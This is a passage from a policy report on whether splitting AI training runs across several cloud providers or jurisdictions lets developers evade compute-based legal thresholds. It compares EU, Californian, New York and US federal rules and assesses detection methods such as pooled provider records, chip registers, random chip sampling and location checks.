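A close partnership can create a similar conflict even when the developer and the operator are separate companies. Microsoft operated the machines on which OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, so an outside provider had records of the run. But Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI and used its models in its own products. Heim and colleagues warn that partners who both profit from rapid progress have unusually strong incentives to file false reports together. A cloud company with no stake in its customer's model would be more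 independent, but in a split run it might have records of only one part.

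## Do present rules count a split run as one run?

The European Union, California and New York count a split run as one run because they base legal duties on the total computation used to train a model, wherever the chips are. All three put the duty on the developer. A rule based on the size of a cluster, or on how much one customer uses a cloud service, can miss a split run because each part may be below the limit. The United States ordered or proposed both kinds of rule in 2023 and 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order they were based on in January 2025.

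The table shows how the main rules apply to the earlier example of a developer that splits a run among four cloud companies, with the total now slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule | What it counts | Who reports | The split run | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All computation behind a model, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | One run, ten times the threshold | In force, with fines possible from August 2026 |
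| California's SB 53 | All computation behind a model, above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | One run, just above the threshold | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | All computation behind a model, above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | One run, just above the threshold | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Speed of a cluster in one data center, above 10²⁰ operations per second | Holder of the cluster | Four clusters, each at 7 percent of the threshold | Revoked January 2025 |
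| Executive Order 14110, cloud customers | A foreign customer's training run, above 10²⁶ operations | Cloud company | Four parts, each about a quarter of the threshold | Still a proposal when Trump revoked the order |
| US export rule of November 2026 | The customer's ownership and location | Chip exporters and data centers | Separate checks on the same customer | Issued November 16 |

### The European Union

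The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's "provider" must then assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider is whoever develops the model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A cloud company that only rents out the chips isn't a provider.

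The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. A developer should include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and may calculate it from its use of chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run, in seconds, H the theoretical speed of each chip and U the share of that speed it achieves. In the example, each company's part comes to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the four parts add up to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission describes adding up periods in which a developer uses different numbers of chips, and the same method works for different sites.

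Low-communication training doesn't complicate the count, because the guidelines include the computation behind every set of parameters that a developer merges or averages. They also include the computation behind any existing parameters from which training starts, so a developer that moves a partly trained model from one cloud company to another has to count the earlier computation.

The count also covers some computation that a cloud company would see only as inference. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement learning here, but the same reasoning should apply to the attempts a model generates during that training. Generating those attempts took up most of the computation in INTELLECT-2.

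Developers don't have to count some work, such as failed experiments, safety tests and the training of separate models that only score the main model's answers. They also don't have to count the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. This last exclusion could leave out more computation than the smaller model's own training uses, even if both models are trained in one building.

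Developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins. If they expect to exceed the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, they should keep monitoring the total as later training adds to it. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, which matters for models near the threshold. The main phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, for example, was only 3 percent below it, so the later stages determine whether the model exceeds it.

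It also makes no difference which country the chips are in. The Act covers foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, and they must appoint a representative in the EU. A run spread over three continents therefore counts in full if the developer places the model on that market. If the developer never does, even a run entirely in Frankfurt might not count. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market, for example if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

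The rules are less clear for runs with several developers. When a consortium has a model developed, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case. Covenant AI would be the natural candidate for provider of Covenant-72B. Training that model took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model, but only about a twentieth of the threshold for the stricter duties. The rules would be much harder to apply to a network with no coordinator.

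The rules also leave a small gap when one company continues training another's model. The second company normally becomes the model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, so two unrelated companies could together exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without either one clearly having to notify the Commission. The gap doesn't arise if the second company is working on the first's behalf.

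The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to impose fines was due to begin on August 2, 2026. If a developer fails to give notice, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the developer. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

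### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that does its main training with one cloud company and reinforcement learning with another has to add the two together.

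The law places additional duties on "large" frontier developers, which PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But a well-funded new company with little revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without taking on the additional duties.

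New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost test as well, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version instead follows California's definition of a frontier model. The old version would have covered less as computing prices fell. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million at the rental prices used earlier, so it would have fallen below the cost test once prices halved. New York now also uses revenue to determine whether the additional duties on large developers apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

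Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act amendments in March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a model trained elsewhere is still covered if its developer offers it in New York. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. That definition fits a company with four suppliers better than a run like Covenant-72B, in which dozens of participants each did part of the training.

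No pooled project is close to either state's threshold. Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in ETO AGORA's policy database, acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states' laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases safety duties on a model's cumulative training compute. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, regardless of how much compute went into them.

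The US federal government imposes no comparable duty. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). In late July, it was still unclear which models would count as frontier models, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). In Congress, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

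A draft bill that circulated in October would set a federal threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objects that the threshold would eventually cover startups far from the frontier. He has a point about cost, since renting enough chips for 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about $19 million at the prices used above.

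### Clusters and cloud customers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies that held very large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose a reporting rule for cloud companies with foreign customers.

For clusters, the threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second at theoretical top speed, and the machines had to be in a single data center. Reaching that speed would take about 101,000 H100 chips. In the four-company example, each company hosts 7,200, and all four together host about 28,900, which is less than a third of the threshold. The rule would therefore have missed this run whether or not the developer split it. A cluster of that size can still do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, while a cluster at the threshold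 would need about 29 days.

The same rule would have required holders to report every cluster in a much larger split run. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run draws 300 megawatts. At the New Carlisle campus's ratio of chips to power, that site would hold the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s, enough to require a report. But the reports would not have shown that the 23 clusters were training one model.

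In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the executive order.

Heim and Egan described the order's plan for cloud companies in their 2023 comment to the department. American companies would have to report any foreign customer that used their service to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. At first, every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would count. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to identify their customers too. The department published a proposal in January 2024, but that too was unfinished a year later.

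Such a rule would not have worked well for the four-company run, because one company's chips could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days even at theoretical top speed. None of the four would have had grounds to report the customer. The rule also would not have covered American customers or any part of a run on an unrelated foreign company's machines. Heim and Egan supported the threshold but wanted the government to monitor smaller customers as well, partly to detect compute structuring. They also warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to countries with weaker rules.

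California nearly adopted a different test in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required customer checks when someone rented enough computing power to train a model it covered. That test depends on what the rented chips could do, so a small share of a run might still qualify. The 7,200 chips at one company could perform 10²⁶ FLOP alone in about 400 days, so whether the company had to check the customer would depend on how long a training run it had to assume.

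### Export rules that ask who the customer is

Newer American rules focus on the customer's identity. In 2023 Heim and Egan pointed out that export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed part of this gap in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. According to PolicyRisk, the rule requires exporters to verify that a cloud service checks its customers and to list its intended remote users if they or their parent companies are in China, Russia or six other places.

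On November 16, the bureau went further with a 132-page interim rule that restricts supplies of AI chips to overseas data centers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Exporters also need new licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centers and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The bureau wants to stop users from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power remotely (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

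Splitting a run doesn't change who owns the developer, so it doesn't get around these checks the way it can get around a limit on each customer's use. A Chinese-owned developer with four suppliers has to get past four checks instead of one. But a customer that passes the checks could train a model of any size without anyone adding up the parts of the run.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary. A company that hosts a quarter of a run may not suspect misuse, and would not have to report it if it did.

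### Does splitting defeat compute thresholds?

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in 2024 that decentralized training might undermine compute thresholds. His essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, begins with an older dilemma. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Lawmakers can raise it, but developers also learn to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a higher threshold lets more capable models through. Ball points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

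Splitting a run gives developers another way to stay below a limit. Ball argues that if cloud companies have to identify only customers who use more than a certain amount of computing, anyone with something to hide can work out from the published threshold how small to make each part of a run. Three or four parts might be enough. He isn't very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would do this, but he thinks some other developer might.

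Ball doubted whether this was technically possible. When he wrote, it was unclear whether a developer could train one model across different companies' data centers, or on different kinds of chips. Both have since worked on a small scale, the first in Orion-100B and the second in Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo.

His argument is convincing for limits on each customer, as the four-company example shows. It is much weaker for the laws of the EU, California and New York, because a developer that splits a run still has one model and the same total to report. The essay doesn't separate these cases clearly. The dilemma about cheaper computing and better methods does affect developers' duties, but it would even if every run happened in one building.

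Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, gave a more practical reply in Transformer. They argued that so few companies own enough chips for a frontier model that a government could track their chip purchases, however many sites they spread the chips over. This works well for Google or Microsoft but less well for a developer that rents, because purchase records would show only that its four suppliers had bought chips.

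### Who would check the developer's total?

An honest developer has no difficulty reporting a split run. It must already know how many chips it has at each site and how busy they are in order to divide each batch of text among the sites, and it pays all the bills.

The laws penalize developers that don't report. Besides the EU's fines, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, and Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers. In New York, the Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the state's detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These measures should work fairly well against a large company, which has customers to lose and many employees who know roughly how big its training runs are.

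They are less useful against the developer Ball had in mind. A small, secretive group may have no public product and few employees who might speak up. If it keeps its model off the European market, it may have no duties under the AI Act. If it does release the model, regulators can test what the model can do, but those tests can't measure how much computation was used to train it. A developer that understated its total could attribute a surprisingly good model to better methods or data, which improve often enough to make this believable.

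A regulator with doubts could ask the cloud companies. But if the developer in the example claimed that the quarter of the run that one company hosted was the whole run, that company's records would support the claim. None of these laws requires the four companies to compare their records.

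## Would providers notice a split run if they pooled their records?

Providers would probably notice a split run if they could tell that they all had the same customer. Four cloud companies that each host a quarter of a training run know how many chips they rented out and for how long, so anyone with all four sets of records could add up the parts. But no common system for doing this seems to exist, and nobody has tested the most detailed proposal for one on real records.

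The proposal targets compute structuring, or dividing a workload so that each part stays below a compute threshold. The term comes from banking, where regulators have long dealt with customers who split cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold.

### Split payments

American banks have to report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They must also combine some smaller transactions, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 in cash at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day, it has to report a single transaction of $11,000.

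A bank adds up only its own transactions, though. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of four banks doesn't trigger this report at any of them. The law therefore also bans splitting cash transactions to avoid the report ("structuring"), whatever the amounts and across any number of banks and days. A bank that suspects structuring must file a separate report of suspicious activity. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's summary of guidance from October 2025, a payment close to $10,000 isn't suspicious in itself. The bank needs some reason to think the customer is avoiding the report, and it may have none if it sees only one of the four deposits.

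A cloud company that hosts a quarter of a run is in much the same position. Intent would be even harder to judge, because developers have ordinary reasons to use several clusters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, or several suppliers. Seferis and Fist propose adding up what a customer does at every provider and sending an inspector to look at the large totals, a method that doesn't depend on intent.

### Adding up the parts

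Each provider first uses the resource test described earlier to label its customers' workloads "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". The test's threshold for total computation is a hundredth of the legal one, so the method also covers workloads far below the legal limit. Banks, by contrast, normally don't report a $9,000 deposit because it is under their reporting limit.

The second stage takes all of one customer's workloads, except those labeled "non-training", and adds up their computation in several ways. It adds together workloads that run one after another, because the developer could have moved a partly trained model from one provider to the next. It also adds together workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, because they could be copies of one model. Other sums include both kinds. The method flags the customer for inspection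 if any sum exceeds the legal threshold or if the computation per second exceeds a speed limit.

Suppose that a developer has five workloads at four providers in half a year, and that the legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Workload | Provider | Time | Computation | Data exchanged with the others | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | January to March | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Much, with B | Training |
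| B | Second | January to March | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Much, with A | Training |
| C | Third | April to June | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Little | Training |
| D | Fourth | January to June | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Little | Potentially training |
| E | First | February | 10²² FLOP | Little | Non-training |

The method excludes E immediately. A followed by C totals 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while B followed by C and A together with B each total 7 × 10²⁵, all below the threshold. A and B together, followed by C, total 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the method flags the customer. It leaves D, which might be a chatbot service, out of the sum because D overlaps with the other workloads but exchanges little data with them. None of the four providers hosted even half of the total.

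The speed limit changes this picture. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For a model at the legal threshold and a limit of three years, this gives

10²⁶ / (3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

About 1,100 H100 chips reach that speed in theory. Workload A is almost five times as fast, so its provider could flag it without anyone else's records. The provider would also flag every other customer with that many chips, including many that only serve finished models. The AI chips that existed at the end of 2025 could form about 14,000 groups of this size, but providers would flag fewer customers than that because many of the chips are in much larger clusters. Seferis and Fist's speed limit would still catch many companies that can't afford frontier training, although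 they expect unnecessary inspections to cost little because only a few companies can.

With such a low speed limit, providers could notice large customers on their own, and pooling would mainly help by showing each customer's total computing. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but make detection depend more on the pooled totals.

Seferis and Fist defend the method by starting from a list of assumptions and reasoning through possible scenarios. They don't report testing it on real workloads, so nobody knows how often it would miss a split run or flag an innocent customer.

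### Do the assumptions hold in late 2026?

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. That was about right for whole runs, but each provider in a split run needs to host only part of it. At the end of 2025, owners outside the top five had about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for more than 600 groups of 7,200 chips, the number each company hosts in the earlier four-company example.

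The largest runs are the hardest for a developer to split among providers while keeping each part below a fixed limit. As Heim and colleagues point out, if training compute keeps growing exponentially, the number of providers needed grows with it. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly today's frontier if the trend has held, would need more than 50 parts to keep each one below 10²⁶. Each part would still occupy almost 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and there can't be many providers with that many to rent. The assumption is therefore safer for runs at the frontier than for runs just above a legal threshold.

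The method also needs reliable customer identities, because it compares only workloads that belong to the same customer. Seferis and Fist think providers can identify customers reliably from the details they already record. But a developer can own several companies, a problem banks have also struggled with. According to the FFIEC, a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. It adds up their transactions only if it finds that they don't operate separately, for example because they share staff and an address or pay each other's expenses. Providers would instead need to treat companies with the same owner as one customer unless they had evidence to the contrary.

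Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks was progressing too slowly. American export rules have since moved it forward by requiring checks on who owns a customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule adds up the computing power that Chinese-owned customers and some others use across "linked data centers", which are sites that share work over a network as one system. The limit on that total is equivalent to about 760 H100s. These checks can show that a customer has a Chinese parent, but they aren't designed to show that two American customers belong to the same developer.

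Another assumption is that the developer is in a hurry. Seferis and Fist expect developers to spend no more than about 18 months on a run and consider a delay of three years or more "effectively safe", because other models would overtake the result. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

longest run = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

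The formula accounts for the better chips, better methods and larger budget that a developer can use by starting later. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.37-fold a year, training methods improve 3-fold, and spending grows 3.5-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.66, so the longest sensible run is 1/2.66 years, or about four and a half months. If an international agreement slowed all three, the limit would rise to about two years. Both figures are well below three years, so the assumption holds for a developer who wants to compete, but not for one who wants a particular dangerous ability and doesn't mind trailing the frontier.

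Pooling also works only if each provider labels its part of the run correctly. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the method fails if customers can pass off training as something else. Seferis and Fist had already argued that disguising a training run can add activity but can't reduce the computation, speed and bandwidth it needs. This is a good argument for their own test, which measures only those resources, but inspectors would still have to distinguish training from serving a popular model.

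Classifiers that examine how the chips behave could reduce that burden, but they are easier to fool. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification that protects customers' privacy as an unsolved problem, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that accuracy falls when training is spread across providers. In simulations, however, Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training from a power meter, and only one worked. Over a full day, their detection method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs using it. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model.

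The assumption that providers report large workloads to each other or to a common body is the one that fails most clearly today. Seferis and Fist say such reporting is only partly implemented but technically easy. The American proposals for it lapsed in January 2025, and the Cloud Security Act would make it voluntary.

### Training that exchanges almost no data

The method adds up simultaneous workloads only if they exchange enough data. Seferis and Fist would set this threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. In the four-company example, each site would send a 2-terabyte gradient about a million times in ordinary training, or about 2 million terabytes in all. Low-communication training reduced that to 5,200 terabytes, which is still a lot of traffic.

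They concede that the method fails if the parts of a run can train while exchanging almost no data, and that detection is even harder if each part can also be small. They mention research in which sections of a model train independently before the developer combines them, but nobody had shown that this works for a frontier model. If it did, they think regulators might need evidence from the chips.

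Seferis and Fist cite low-communication experiments that trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers, with 500 times less traffic than usual. They thought it unclear whether such methods would scale. Covenant-72B has since reached 72.7 billion parameters and merged up to 20 copies at a time. With its compression and synchronization interval, each company in the example would send about 950 terabytes, which is roughly 2,200 times less than in ordinary training but still as much data as 475 complete copies of the model being trained.

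Methods have therefore advanced much more in scale than in eliminating traffic, and even Covenant-72B was far below the frontier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a simulation to predict that low-communication training could exceed every current legal threshold, but the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to escaping notice in pooled records, because the machines that generate attempts send back only text. The 2025 article in Transformer likewise names reinforcement learning as the development most likely to make monitoring harder.

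Providers could lower the data threshold as methods improve, but more ordinary customers would then exceed it. It would be simpler to ignore traffic and add up all of a customer's large workloads. In the invented case, that would bring D into the total and give the inspector one more workload to ask about. It would also flag developers who train two unrelated models at once, but this seems acceptable, since few customers are likely to rent thousands of chips from several providers at the same time. The method would depend mainly on rental records, which are hard to falsify, and on knowing who the customer is.

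### Is detection easy or hard?

Heim and Pilz expect monitoring to be fairly easy because so few companies own enough chips. Transformer adds that, for rented chips, the government could set up a program for cloud companies to share information, so that a malicious customer couldn't escape notice by splitting a run among them.

Kryś and colleagues are less confident. They expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information, and they doubt that a split run's traffic will stay recognizable. INTELLECT-1's copies synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and developers could probably obscure the pattern further. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* is more pessimistic and predicts that traffic monitoring will favor the developer.

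Both sides regard shared records as decisive and disagree mainly about how soon pooling could happen. So far, events have supported Kryś and colleagues. The claim in Transformer's article is about a program that a government could create, and more than a year later none appears to have done so.

Kryś and colleagues also have the better argument about traffic patterns. Google's newer methods spread the exchanges over the whole run, so even a developer that isn't hiding anything may not produce the periodic pattern that Seferis and Fist expect. This weakens detection by one provider much more than detection from pooled records, since four rental records add up to the same total whatever the traffic looks like.

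### What sharing would require

Providers would have to share only a few facts about each large workload, such as the customer, the number of chips, the dates and the amount of data exchanged. They wouldn't need to look at code or training data. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. Every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, so someone would first have to verify each customer's identity and assign the identifier. Identifiers would also provide little anonymity, because few customers rent 10,000 chips and a rival could often guess who the customer was.

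*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a more basic objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. The think tank considers customer checks by cloud companies incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules. This objection seems stronger for individuals than for companies that rent thousands of chips. Those companies instead have trade secrets to protect, such as how many chips they use to train a model.

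Competition law is another obstacle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for cloud customers and develop their own AI models. American and European law generally restricts competitors from exchanging sensitive information about customers, prices and capacity, because they could use it to coordinate instead of competing. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers might start exchanging information voluntarily before a regulator exists, but this would carry the greatest legal risk. Providers would be safer if a law required them to report to a public body that kept each company's data from the others.

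FinCEN offers a model for such a body. Banks file their cash reports through one electronic system within 15 days and keep copies for five years. If a similar deadline started when a customer's rental crossed the reporting threshold, the body could learn of a 100-day run while most of it was still ahead. The body would need engineers who could inspect a workload, the legal power to do so, and strong security, since a list of who is training what would interest competitors and spies. In the EU, the Commission already receives notices from developers about large models, and it could check them against reports from providers.

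The banking system also shows how such reporting can go wrong. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained to FinCEN in June that outdated thresholds encourage reports of little value. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the 1970s, and lawmakers of both parties want to raise it, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026). A compute threshold would become outdated much faster, because chips and training methods keep improving.

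Even a well-run system would have gaps if some countries stayed out. If one of the four companies in the example were in such a country, the pooled records would show only 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the 10²⁶ threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that customers can divide their work between jurisdictions as well as providers. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2026) report that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They think Chinese companies probably prefer this to renting in the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily there. A purely American reporting system could give secretive customers another reason to rent abroad.

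The United States has some influence over foreign providers because many need American chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that, under the November rule, suppliers need a license to send chips to a data center if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster adds that data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. The government could attach reporting duties to chip exports in the same way, but other countries might resist having customer records sent to Washington, and providers that use Chinese chips could ignore the requirement.

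## What could reveal a run that providers' records miss?

Checks that track chips, money and people are the most likely to reveal a run that providers' records miss. A developer can spread a run over many sites, but it needs at least as many chips as it would at one site, and someone has to sell them, pay for them and keep them running. Satellite images become less useful as the sites get smaller. All these checks matter most where pooled provider records have gaps, for example when a developer owns its machines or rents them in a country that doesn't share records. In late 2026, several of these checks were only partly in place or had only been proposed.

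### A register of chips

A chip register lists who owns AI chips and where they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an especially strict one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would have banned the training run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and required approval for Covenant-72B's.

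Every country would have to register all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Countries would have 120 days to compile it, would update it every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 partly because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This calculation is for one cluster working alone, so the draft adds rules for runs split across clusters. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work together on one task. The last condition covers low-communication training, which can use much slower links. The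 draft also limits the memory of unregistered clusters, forbids owners from splitting clusters to avoid registration, and restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

These rules make a secret split run illegal, but governments would still have to find it. In the earlier example of a run divided among four cloud companies, each company hosts 7,200 chips, 450 times the limit, so the register would list all four clusters. A run spread over hundreds of tiny clusters would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 within 100 days, but those of 16 only in the second year, well after the treaty's 120-day deadline. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that distributed training weakens rules based on cluster size, at a rising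 cost to the developer, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and inspections.

The treaty is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it. An American precedent, the cluster reporting rule in the revoked Executive Order 14110, had a threshold about 6,300 times as high as the treaty's.

### Purchases and payments

Sales records can show whether a register is complete. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, so investigators could follow new chips from a few factories. Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

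Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors check random samples of chips throughout the chips' lives, from manufacture to destruction. A standard formula shows how well this could work:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of chips that are missing from their registered locations and n is the number that inspectors check. Suppose a register listed all 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, and 28,900 of them, as many as in the four-company example, had disappeared into a secret run. Inspectors who checked about 1,600 chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Splitting the run across more sites wouldn't help the developer, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of sites. But smuggled chips would be missing too. Even by the lowest estimate,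 they would outnumber the chips in the secret run by more than three to one, so a missing chip would not be evidence of a secret run.

Sampling also wouldn't expose the four-company run itself, because rented chips stay where the register says they are. The developer's accounts might expose it, because all four cloud companies bill the same customer, for a total of about $190 million at the rental prices used earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a company's spending makes sense, and give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. They treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks, because a company can forge documents.

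Companies already undergo financial audits, but auditors look for false accounts rather than undeclared training runs. If a developer splits a run among suppliers, its accounts still show the same total spending. The developer would hide that total better by splitting the payments among companies it secretly controls, unless ownership checks like those in the American export rule of November 2026 exposed the connection.

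### Chips that report their location

A chip could also help prove its location. In one design, a server sends the chip a question, the chip replies with a digital signature that no other chip can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals take time to travel through optical fiber, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay.

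The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check that exported chips haven't reached China illegally. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists the options as location signals, inspections and companies' own statements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country the chips are in.

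The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had just agreed to add three chip-export bills, possibly including this one, to the annual defense bill. According to the passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not apply to a run inside the United States.

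Splitting a run doesn't weaken a location check, because the check works on each chip separately. But the check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. If the four companies in the example were all in permitted countries, every chip would pass. Scher and colleagues add that today's chips would need a software update to report their location, that owners could refuse to install it, and that a determined government could probably defeat the check.

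### Satellite images and electricity

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it needs electrical substations and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Outside government, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI already track the capacity of large data centers.

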